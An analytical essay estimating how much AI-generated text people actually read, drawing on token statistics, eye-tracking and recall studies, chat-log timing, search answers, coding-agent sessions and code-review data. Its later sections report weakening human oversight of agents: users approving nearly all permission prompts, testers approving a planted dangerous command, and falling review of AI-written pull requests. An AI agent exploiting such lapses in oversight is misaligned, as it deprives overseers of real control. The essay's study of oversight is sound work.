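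The Decoder's explanation for the growth is weaker than its conclusion. Between early 2024 and late 2025, the average OpenRouter request grew by about 4,750 tokens, and about 4,500 of those were input. Doubling the reasoning in a request with 6,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens would add at most 400 tokens, or 6%. Reasoning can greatly increase a token total only where inputs are short, such as "Hi" typed into a chat app. Much of Google's traffic may have short inputs, but Google has not published the figures needed to check. A token total is also a poor measure of computing effort, because a cached token takes much less work to process than a new one. Providers charge roughly a tenth as much for cached tokens, according to Zhu and colleagues.

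Pichai has called tokens one way to measure the growth of AI, which is reasonable when the kind of work stays the same. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a data services company in Guizhou whose use rose from just under 3 billion tokens a day in January to nearly 12 billion in April, while its daily orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000. The company used about 43,000 tokens per order in both months, so its token count tracked its workload well. But the count didn't show how much people read, since 43,000 tokens would be about 32,000 words, and presumably nobody reads that much to fill an order.

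### Requests behind Google's API rate

Google's API handles 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 46 trillion a day. Dividing the daily total by the average number of tokens per request gives the number of requests a day, and multiplying that by the average output length in words gives the number of words generated a day.

| If the average request resembled | Tokens per request | Requests a day | Output words a day |
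|---|---|---|---|
| A short API call, with an assumed 400 output tokens | 1,300 | 35 billion | 10.6 trillion |
| CompanyX's average | 6,260 | 7.4 billion | 2.3 trillion |
| OpenRouter's average | 6,400 | 7.2 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| The 43 developers' coding agents | 154,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.12 trillion |

The middle two rows give the most plausible single answers, since both come from traffic that mixes chat, coding and other software. About 7 billion requests a day would be somewhat more than the previous section's estimate of 5.1 billion ChatGPT messages a day. But the highest count in the table is more than 100 times the lowest, even though all the counts come from the same published rate.

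The average is also misleading when requests vary widely in length. Suppose that short API calls used 10% of Google's tokens and coding agents used the other 90%. The short calls would come to about 3.5 billion a day and the agents' requests to about 270 million, or only 7% of all requests. The share of outputs that people read would then depend almost entirely on the short calls, even though they used only a tenth of the tokens.

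It matters just as much whether Google's rate includes cached tokens, which is unclear. If it doesn't, a coding agent's average request counts as about 7,100 tokens instead of 154,000, and the last row of the table rises from 0.3 billion requests a day to 6.5 billion.

O'Shei (2026), in *Google's token volume reflects internal search integration*, claims that a significant portion of the API rate comes from Google's own Search and office software, but gives no source. In its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), which is better evidence, Alphabet still attributed the rate to its customers' direct use. Pichai's third-quarter wording, as O'Shei reports it, was looser and referred only to "first-party model APIs". If O'Shei is right, requests are probably shorter on average than OpenRouter's, and more numerous, because search queries contain little text.

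Few of these requests are likely to come from a person who reads each answer before asking the next question. On CompanyX, about half of the requests from the same user to the same model arrived within a tenth of a second of the previous one, and about 80% arrived within ten seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person reads 40 words in ten seconds. Some of these users are probably companies whose apps serve many people at once, so someone else may have read the earlier output, but the person or program sending the next request had usually not read much of it.

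### A reading-time ceiling for China

Another check is the number of words a population could read in a day, which sets an upper limit on how much AI output it reads, whatever the requests look like. China is the easiest country to test because it has a national token total, which was over 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026) reports that a Tencent executive gave the same figure for July. This lends the total some support, although he may have been repeating the official number.

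Suppose first that every token were output text. At 0.75 words a token, and an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, each of China's 1.4 billion people would need to read for

$$\frac{500 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{1.4 \times 10^{9} \times 240 \times 60} \approx 18.6 \text{ hours a day.}$$

That would leave everyone, including infants, a little over five hours for sleep and everything else. But more than nine tenths of the tokens are probably input, and only about half the population uses the services, since Global Times reports that China had more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June. The next table adjusts for both, and its last column uses the lower estimate of 200 trillion tokens a day from the previous section.

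| Output as share of tokens | 500 trillion, per inhabitant | 500 trillion, per user | 200 trillion, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6 hours | 37 hours | 15 hours |
| 6%, as on OpenRouter | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 54 minutes |
| 0.34%, as with the 43 developers | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 3 minutes |

ChatGPT's weekly users send an average of 4.3 messages a day, which gives a rough idea of how long people spend reading in AI apps. If every answer had 300 words and users read every word, they would read for a little over five minutes a day. Chinese users may well differ, and time spent in an app also includes typing and waiting. Still, the 2.2 hours a day each Chinese user would need to read all the output is about 25 times as long. If output is 6% of China's tokens and Chinese users read about as much as ChatGPT's, they read no more than about 4% of the output words. With the lower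 total of 200 trillion tokens, the limit is about 10%.

During a shopping festival in November 2026, a livestreamer sold 100,000 monthly memberships of QwenWork, Alibaba's AI office tool, in half an hour. According to Global Times, the memberships total about 2 trillion tokens, or 20 million per member. By the same arithmetic, if a member used the full allowance and all of it came back as text, reading one day's output would take 35 hours. If only 0.34% were output, as for the developers, it would take 7 minutes.

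The strength of the ceiling depends on the output share used to calculate it. The first row rules out the idea that the 500 trillion tokens are mostly text for people to read, since even someone who read twice as fast would need more than nine hours a day. The second row makes it implausible that people read most of the output, but its output share was measured mainly outside China. The third row gives almost no reason to doubt that people read the output, since most could spare eight minutes a day. Any doubt would have to come from other evidence, such as how developers work with their agents.

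A ceiling also cannot show that anybody reads the output, since users with eight minutes available could read all of it or none. The ceiling applies only to text. If half of China's output tokens were video and pictures, the 2.2 hours of reading per user would fall to 1.1, and the limit on the share of words read would double. The conversion of 0.75 words per token is a rule for English, and Chinese text may have more or fewer tokens per minute of reading.

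## How much of a chat or search answer the person who asked reads

People may leave most of the words in AI answers unread, even when they have time to read them all. In a chat app, the person asking is usually waiting for the answer, so they probably at least glance at most answers. The main uncertainty is how much of each answer they take in. The evidence comes from eye-tracking, a memory test, and logs of what people did next. Reading is harder to judge for AI answers in search results, because they often appear when the person only wanted a list of links.

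### What people look at

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked people's gaze while they read answers to their own questions. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who questioned chatbots about topics they chose from a list. About ten times a second, a program used the worker's webcam to estimate where on the screen they were looking, and the site recorded the mouse's position. The final data cover 1,336 tasks by 59 workers.

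On average, workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than the rest. They reached the end of short answers quickly and went back over them, but they moved more slowly through long answers and spent more of their time near the top. Individual records varied widely. In some, the worker read steadily to the end. In others, the worker read up to a point and then went back, or read almost nothing.

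Ordinary users probably read less than these workers did. The workers had to ask at least three questions on each topic, spend at least 90 seconds on it, score the answers and write a summary. The researchers also set minimums for how much of the text a worker viewed and how much of the gaze data fell inside the answer box. Of 83 workers, 39 fell below at least one minimum, and the researchers removed 24 whose summaries were also weak. Poor webcam tracking may explain some of the 39, but removing those 24 will have excluded some of the workers who read least.

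Workers were also more likely to prefer an answer the further they had read into it. Chang and colleagues say this is because people tend to finish answers they like. If that is right, people read less of a bad answer, and the average from four well-known models will overstate how much people read on a service with weaker answers.

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people as they judged model-written answers, and found that they read the answers they preferred differently from the ones they didn't. The answers came from an existing collection rather than from questions the participants had asked, so the study is better evidence about how people compare texts than about how much they read of answers to their own questions.

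Even with good gaze data, an estimate has to define whether skimming counts as reading. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) describes reading as going through a text in order and in full, and skimming as quickly picking out the most important parts in no fixed order. It cites eye-tracking studies that found skimming to be very common, because it saves time. This estimate counts skimming as reading part of an answer, so a person who looks for one date in a 400-word answer and finds it in the second line has read the output, but perhaps only 5% of its words.

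### What people remember of a text they just wrote with AI

Researchers can also test people on a text to find out whether they read it. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked 62 people aged 18 to 30 to write an announcement or a roommate advertisement with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. Participants used a chat window beside an editable draft and spent about 22 minutes on average. When they submitted the draft, the system picked out individual facts and generated a four-option question about each.

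Participants answered 881 of 1,187 questions correctly, or 74%. Someone who had read nothing would get about a quarter right by guessing. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, the share they knew, $k$, satisfies

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.742, \quad \text{so} \quad k \approx 0.66.$$

So people knew roughly two thirds of the facts in a text they had just finished, which other people were meant to act on.

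People probably take in less of an ordinary chat answer. These participants had chosen what to keep in the draft and revised it many times, and some of the facts were in their initial instructions. An answer to a passing question doesn't get that attention. But the test misses some reading, because people can read a fact and fail to recognise it a few minutes later. Two thirds is a reasonable guide to how much people take in of a text they have a reason to care about.

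### Copies, ratings and surveys

Chat companies can't test their users, but they can record what people do on the page. Mei and colleagues built a program that uses mouse movements, scrolling, copying and editing to predict whether a person will recognise a given fact. When given one recognised fact and one missed fact, it scored the recognised one higher about 81% of the time. Sustained activity, such as returning to a passage, revising it or checking it against the chat, was more informative than any isolated signal. Copying alone is weak evidence that someone read an answer, since a person can paste 500 words into an email without reading them.

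How much of an answer the user reads also depends on what it is for. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, classified 37,845 conversations and found that in most of them the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as a text, a translation or code. Translation was the most common single topic. Someone who translates a letter into a language they don't know can't understand the result, although the recipient may read it.

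Ratings cover too few answers to be much help in measuring how much people read. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up. The rate is higher on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors send one question to two anonymous models and compare the answers. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that visitors reacted to at least one message in 13% of conversations and cast a final vote in 36%, but comparing answers is the purpose of the site.

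A rating doesn't prove that the person read the answer either. To save money, compar:IA sometimes showed visitors a stored answer that the same model had already given to the same question instead of a new one, choosing between the two at random. New answers appeared bit by bit, usually over several seconds, while stored ones typically filled their side of the screen in 0.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call it superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once.

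Chen and colleagues suggest that people may give an answer credit for work they can see, or may follow text more easily as it appears and skim a block that arrives all at once. Their data can't separate the two explanations. The penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for answers over 1,500, which is what skimming would produce, but the trend with length was not statistically clear. Either way, many of the votes must have reflected something other than careful reading.

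Surveys are even weaker evidence of how much of an answer people read. Researchers can ask people whether they usually finish the answers they get, but few people could say what fraction they read on a particular day last week. Mei and colleagues note that self-reports depend on memory and often disagree with measured performance.

### The timing method

Chat logs normally record when each message was sent, so an analyst can find answers that nobody could have read in full. The method has five steps.

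1. Count the words in the visible answer, leaving out any hidden reasoning. Call this $W$.
2. Measure the gap in seconds, $g$, between the moment the answer began to appear and the moment the person sent the next message.
3. Calculate the reading speed that the gap implies, in words per minute: $v = 60W/g$.
4. Choose a speed above which nobody could read every word, and mark every answer whose implied speed exceeds it.
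5. Divide the number of marked answers by the number of all answers, including those that nobody followed up.

Suppose a 400-word answer appears and the person sends a new message 20 seconds later. At the 240 words a minute this estimate uses for ordinary reading, the person had time to read 80 words, a fifth of the answer.

The implied reading speed depends on when the timing starts and what else the person did during the gap. If the person spent 10 of the 20 seconds typing, only 10 were left for reading, and the implied speed doubles to 2,400 words a minute. If the log starts timing when the answer is complete, and the text had already been appearing for 15 seconds, the person had 35 seconds to read and the implied speed falls to about 690. A cautious limit would be 600 words a minute, which allows for very fast readers. All three versions of the example exceed it, so it is safe to conclude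 that the person didn't read the whole answer. That conclusion would not be safe for an answer with an implied speed of 700, because counting the time the text was appearing could bring the speed below 600.

The marked answers give only the minimum number of answers that were not read in full. Suppose 39 of 100 answers have a next message, and 10 of those messages came too quickly for the person to have read the whole answer. Then at least 10% of the answers were not read in full, and at most 90% were. The method can't narrow this range, because a person who waits an hour before replying may have been reading carefully or doing something else.

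### Public logs and donated histories

WildChat is the obvious dataset to try this on. Its operators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their conversations, and the largest public release covers April 2023 to July 2025. For every reply, the log records when the provider created it and when the full text had arrived. Chen and colleagues used these times to study whether slow replies discourage people from continuing. They did not calculate reading speeds, and they write that the source provides evidence only about continuation.

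In WildChat, users sent another message after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. With about 4.4 million replies in 2.7 million conversations, that means users followed up on roughly 39% of all replies. The timing method, which needs a next message, would miss the other 61% or so.

Other collections differ widely. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chat services had made public through share links. The number of exchanges minus the number of conversations is the number of answers that were followed by another message.

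| Collection | Answers with a next message |
|---|---|
| WildChat, first replies | 17.6% |
| WildChat, later replies | 73.5% |
| WildChat, all replies | About 39% |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT | 81% |
| ShareChat, Perplexity | 29% |

The two ChatGPT collections differ largely because of how their conversations were selected. People share conversations that they think are worth showing to somebody, which tend to be long and which they have presumably read. ShareChat is therefore a poor sample for estimating how much ordinary users read, although its timestamps are useful. The method covers even less of some commercial traffic. In the DeepSeek-R1 records that *ServeGen* analysed, almost 10% of requests came from conversations with more than one exchange.

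Yan and colleagues came close to applying the timing method. For ChatGPT and Grok, the two services with usable timestamps, they compared the length of each answer with the time until the user's next message. The average gap grew with answer length up to around 4,000 to 6,000 characters, or very roughly 700 to 1,000 English words, and then levelled off. If people read every word, the gap should keep growing, so the levelling-off suggests that they stop reading or start skimming partway through long answers. This agrees with the gaze data.

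However, length explained at most about a tenth of a percent of the variation in gaps, with a correlation of 0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok. The average gaps were also long, at 1,580 seconds for ChatGPT and 931 for Grok, even after the researchers removed the longest 1%. ChatGPT's answers averaged 1,230 tokens, or about 920 words, so dividing the averages gives a reading speed of about 35 words a minute, much slower than people normally read. A small number of people who came back hours later dominate the average, so an analyst has to work with individual short gaps instead.

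Timestamps can also be unreliable. *Raincheck* (2026), a paper about running models more efficiently, used gaps between messages in ShareChat conversations that included images. According to the paper, an answer's recorded time comes before the answer is complete, so the gap after it can include time the model spent writing. The researchers dropped conversations with any gap below one second, including some negative gaps, which reduced the sample from 119 gaps to 102.

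Some research assumes that people read everything. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) gives invented conversations realistic pauses by drawing a reading speed, a typing speed and a generation speed at random, then calculating each delay from the length of the text. Such delays can't be used as evidence of how much people read, because the calculation assumes they read all of it.

Donated chat histories would be the best material for measuring how much of an answer people read. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected complete ChatGPT exports from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to study what they used it for, what they talked about and how they engaged with it. The exports cover 202,590 conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. Because each one contains a person's whole timestamped history, an analyst could time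 even many of the answers that end a conversation, by checking when the person started their next chat. Someone who opens a new chat eight seconds after getting a 600-word answer did not read it all. The participants were paid online workers and two thirds were men, so the result would be less representative of ChatGPT's users in general.

What a user writes next can be better evidence that they read an answer than when they write it. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, and their categories include follow-up clarifications and apologies from ChatGPT. A student who points out a mistake in an answer has read at least that part of it. The study aimed to explain why students kept using ChatGPT or stopped, but the same categories could identify answers that people must have read.

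### Why fast replies and missing replies both mislead

Timing can make people seem to read less than they do. Someone may send a second question right away and then scroll back to read both answers, or paste an answer into a document and read it later. When an answer is bad, its first line may be enough to show that the model misunderstood the question, so it is reasonable to rephrase without reading the rest.

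The time between messages can make people seem to read more than they do. Someone may leave for ten minutes and return with a new question, and the log doesn't show whether they read the answer before leaving. A missing follow-up is also ambiguous. More than 80% of first replies in WildChat had no follow-up, and the people who received them may have got what they needed or closed the tab before the text appeared.

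Chen and colleagues' data suggest that some people give up when they have to wait for an answer. On compar:IA, about 23% of visitors asked a second question. After adjusting for other differences, the share was 3.6 percentage points lower in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth. Some of these visitors may have left before their answers were finished, leaving the end unread. The effect was small and concentrated in the slowest fifth of conversations, so it can't account for much unread text on a service that answers quickly.

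### AI answers in search results

Google and other search engines now put model-written answers on some result pages, often above the links. Someone who searches for "train times Leeds" may get three paragraphs when they wanted a link to the railway's website. The answer may never come into view, or the person may ignore it. Search engines also shorten some answers, and people can't read the rest unless they click a button.

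Recording which part of the page is on the screen shows whether the answer was visible, and for how long. Counting how often people press the button that reveals the rest of the answer shows how often they wanted more than the opening. Someone who scrolls past an answer in half a second probably didn't read it. Mei and colleagues describe earlier research that used time on a page, scrolling and cursor movements to estimate people's interest in search results, so search companies have well-tested ways to measure all of this. Google's published user counts don't show how long an answer stayed on the screen.

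Clicks on links are much less useful for estimating how many answers people read. If 100 people see an AI answer and 10 click a link, the other 90 may all have read the answer and left satisfied, or may all have ignored it and found what they needed in the text under an ordinary result. A fall in clicks is some evidence that people find the AI answer sufficient, but it can't be converted into a number of answers read. Chang and colleagues similarly note that chatbot users seldom click the links they are given, and that when they do, it is unclear what the click means.

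The timing method is also weak for search. Perplexity, which combines a chatbot with web search, is the service in ShareChat most like a search page. Only 29% of its answers were followed by another message, because most of its users asked one question and stopped. Its answers averaged about 570 tokens, or roughly 430 words, which take nearly two minutes to read in full.

The range for chat fits Google's AI Mode better than the range for answers that appear beside ordinary results, because people choose to open AI Mode and type a question to a model.

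### The ranges for chat and search

The table gives a low, a middle and a high figure for each channel. The chat figures are judgements guided by the studies above, while the search figures are assumptions not based on any measured reading rate. All the figures cover only answers meant for a person to see, not hidden reasoning or the app's background calls.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
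| Chat: answers read at least in part | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Chat: words read in those answers | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| Chat: share of all answer words read | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Search: answers that come into view and get noticed | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Search: noticed answers read at least in part | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Search: share of all answers read at least in part | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Search: words read in those answers | 35% | 50% | 75% |
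| Search: share of all answer words read | 10% | 30% | 60% |

For chat, the middle figure is 85%, on the assumption that people at least start reading most of the answers they ask for. The other 15% are answers that people copy without looking, abandon while waiting, or replace at once by asking a better question. The low figure is for a service where people mostly request finished text and pass it on.

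The middle figure is that people read 60% of the words in those answers. This is slightly below the two thirds of facts that Mei and colleagues' participants knew, because those participants had more reason to pay attention. The high figure of 80% allows for facts that people read but failed to recognise. The low figure of 35% assumes that people read the opening of a long answer and skim the rest.

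Long answers lower the share of all words that get read, because they contain most of the words and people read a smaller share of each one. Suppose someone reads all of a 100-word answer and 200 words of a 900-word answer. On average they read 61% of each answer, but only 300 of the 1,000 words, or 30%. The difference between these two measures matters more as answers get longer. WildChat's replies averaged about 520 tokens, according to Yan and colleagues, and ChatGPT's answers in ShareChat averaged 1,230, although people may be more likely to share conversations with long answers.

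The search figures are lower because people have two extra chances to skip the answer, and the range is wider because there is less evidence. If a search company published how often its AI answers stay on the screen for, say, five seconds, that would remove most of the uncertainty about the share of answers read. The share of words read would still be uncertain, since people can read only about 20 words in five seconds.

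A search engine that stores answers and shows the same one to many people would need a higher figure. A stored answer is one output however many people see it, and it counts as read if any of them reads it. If each person has a 30% chance of reading an answer, and ten people see it, the chance that at least one of them reads it is

$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 97\%.$$

This assumes the ten people decide independently, which is generous, because an answer that is badly placed or obviously wrong will put off most of them. On compar:IA, ten questions accounted for 62% of the answers the site could have reused from its store, so reuse may be concentrated in a few very common questions. Rare questions would still get a new answer each time, which only one person could read.

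## How much of the work of software and agents is read

Chat users are usually there to see the answer, but most of what a model returns to programs and agents goes straight into other software. How much of that output people read depends on how often someone is waiting for it and how much of the rest a developer or colleague looks at later.

### Requests with nobody waiting

The nearest published figure comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people and businesses use Claude. Its September 2025 edition found that 77% of business uses of the API followed automation patterns, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The share was about 50% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where people typed the requests and presumably looked at most of the answers. An automated use in this sense therefore often has a reader, so the 77%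 isn't the share of API outputs that nobody reads.

The API figure also covers only customers who call Claude directly through Anthropic, not those who buy access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The share may have fallen a little since 2025. In the March 2026 edition, based on one week of February traffic, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use had risen slightly in both the API and Claude.ai.

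The June edition describes a change in the other direction. A year earlier, people mostly used Claude for conversation, but long agent tasks now make up a growing share of use. When people produce a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session contains a single human prompt (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who replies 13 times has probably read a good deal along the way, but someone who writes one prompt may read only the finished article.

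The number of requests per instruction gives a better idea of how often nobody is waiting. The 43 developers in the earlier section averaged 8.8 requests for each instruction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If an action takes about one request, roughly one request in ten follows directly from something a person typed, and the other nine follow from the previous output.

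That ratio applies only to interactive sessions, where a person exchanges messages with the agent. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, which it called "a substantial share of activity" and which presumably includes agents started by a script or timer. If non-interactive use made up half of all requests, only about one request in twenty would follow from a person typing a message.

OpenRouter serves a different group, developers and end users who choose among more than 300 models from over 60 providers. More than half of the usage comes from outside the United States. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a rise in "agentic inference", in which a model works through several steps with tools. Programming has grown to more than half of OpenRouter's tokens, which fits that description because agents do more programming than anything else. But agents resend so much earlier text with each request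 that their share of requests must be well below their share of tokens. Some of the programming comes from people who paste code into a chat window and wait for the reply.

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex.

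A person can be involved in a task without reading most of its steps. On the other hand, Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff later review the results in their own systems. The sample also gives more weight to long runs, which contain more tool calls. The 27% is a rough guide to the share of agent steps with no human involvement, and people may read only a small fraction of the other 73%.

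### What a developer sees of one instruction

During a run, a developer may see a plan to approve, requests for permission to run particular commands, and much of the agent's reading, testing and editing as it scrolls past. At the end, the developer gets a final message and the changed files.

In the interactive sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, counting everything between one prompt and the next. Reading that takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute. A typical session has about four turns, or 9,600 words, which take 40 minutes to read. The closing messages are much shorter. In the tests of Gemma and Qwen without reasoning, messages to the user made up between 2% and 30% of agents' output. At those rates, about 50 to 700 words of a 2,400-word turn would be addressed to the developer.

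Few people can read an agent's output as fast as it appears. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic, and a person reads 180 words in that time. The median turn probably contains fewer words than the average one, so the gap between the words produced and the words a person can read is smaller than it looks, but text still appears faster than anyone could read it. The longest turns give people time to read, but hardly anyone would sit and watch for that long. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

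Skilled users get more text for each prompt. Anthropic had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Reading everything would take a novice two and a half minutes per prompt and an expert more than 13. If both spend the same few minutes on each result, the expert reads a smaller share, though perhaps a better-chosen one.

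Interruptions are some evidence that people read intermediate output. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users keep an eye on the agent instead of approving each step. That's plausible, but people also interrupt for other reasons. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can notice without reading anything. In about 32% the user supplied missing context or a correction, probably after reading something that was wrong. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do this in about 3% of their turns. That is a minimum for how often they read the output, because people who read and find nothing wrong don't interrupt.

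### Approving commands without reading them

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default. Anyone who kept this setting and read every prompt would have read a large part of what the agent did, but many users switched it off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

These figures cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was averaging about five a day. The 40% describes these heavy users. Because they send a disproportionate number of requests, the share of requests that ran without approval was probably higher than the share of sessions.

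Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports figures that fit the approval fatigue Mitchell and colleagues describe. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. A plan gives people more to disagree with, which could explain some of the difference, but users probably also read the prompts less carefully. Many have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allows certain commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

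Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and 910 testers (86%) approved it. Some of them may have read the command and failed to see the danger. But testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. They were probably paying less attention by then, since they are unlikely to have become worse at recognising danger within an hour or two.

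One reason for caution about the test is that the testers weren't working on their own projects, where a mistake would have affected them. Another is that Anthropic published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. But the 97% comes from ordinary use and doesn't depend on the test.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from August 14, 2026. A program now examines each action and stops the risky ones, and the user sees a prompt only occasionally. Those prompts were one occasion when people read intermediate output, so figures from early 2026 probably overstate how much they read now.

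### Code that colleagues review

Developers who don't read an agent's commands may still read its code. On most software teams, developers propose changes to the shared code in a *pull request*, which colleagues can inspect before someone merges it. Reviewers generally read at least part of the code, and their reviews leave records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the number had nearly doubled, and about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

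| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, early 2025 = 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review, early 2025 = 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that people reviewed rose even as the share fell. If the company had 100 pull requests in some period of early 2025, people would have reviewed 89 of them. In the same period of 2026 it would have had 310, and people would have reviewed about 211, more than twice as many. The number that no colleague reviewed would have risen ninefold, from 11 to 99.

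Reviewers also seem to have looked less closely. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and the ones AI wrote were longer, with a median of 66 changed lines against 41. A reviewer can still read a change carefully and approve it without comment, especially if it is short and correct.

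When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Review seems to have fallen because of the volume of code, whether AI or people wrote it. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools and had a target to meet, so other firms may be some way behind it. Late in the study, it also began to approve some pull requests automatically, which other firms may not have done.

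Studies of open-source projects, whose code and review records are public, give different estimates of how many agent-written pull requests get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that agents opened on popular projects, and about 84% have either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a lower figure of 61.4% from Duma and colleagues (2026).

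These are probably the same pull requests. Only 12,975 of the 33,596 had a review of any kind, which leaves 61.4% with none. The lower figure therefore seems to count pull requests that neither a person nor an agent reviewed, and the higher one, 84%, adds those that only agents reviewed. If so, the two figures come from the same evidence, and 84% is the right one for the share that no human read. Even that may be too high, since a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a record of having read it.

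*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) gives a much more favourable picture. The share of agents' pull requests merged with no review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for humans' pull requests. The difference may be partly because the 33,596 pull requests were collected in 2025, when agents were new to most projects. The paper may also count reviews by bots, in which case the improvement could reflect the same spread of automated review that He and colleagues saw. Projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes.

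*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) has the most recent data, which covers the open-source projects of 224 organisations that work on AI, up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, although the gap disappears if each contributor counts equally. People reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from accounts that had at least 300 merged in a quarter, usually with the help of automation. Colleagues apparently still review what a developer produces with one agent, but often not what an account produces in bulk.

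Review comments per line fell further than the review rate. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output grew to 2.8 times its earlier level. Together, these figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments in total as before, or a few more.

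### Reading everything at Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's own engineers work with far more AI-written code than this. Mint, citing the company's filing, reports that Claude wrote 90% of code contributions in September 2026 and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

The two numbers don't fit together well. If both count the same thing, the remaining 10%, written by people, would be 4.5 times everything the average engineer contributed in 2024. Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to be typing that much more by hand. The filing may count contributions in one case and lines in the other, or some AI-written code may carry a person's name. The multiple of 45 may also include generated files and code that someone only moved, which nobody needs to read closely.

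Taking the 45 at face value, an engineer who needed ten minutes to read a day's code in 2024 would now need seven and a half hours. Colleagues can't take over much of the reading, because each of them has 45 times as much code too. The actual time depends on how much an engineer wrote in 2024, which the published figures don't include. If $L$ is the number of lines per engineer per day in 2024 and $s$ is the reading speed in lines per hour, the time needed each day is

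$$T = \frac{45\,L}{s}.$$

The next table uses two reading speeds. The faster is 1,440 lines an hour, the speed at which someone would read a newspaper (240 words a minute, at ten words a line). The slower is 300 lines an hour, an assumed speed for reading code closely enough to follow what it does.

| Lines a day in 2024 (assumed) | Lines a day in 2026 | Time at 1,440 lines an hour | Time at 300 lines an hour |
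|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 38 minutes | 3 hours |
| 50 | 2,250 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| 100 | 4,500 | 3 hours 8 minutes | 15 hours |

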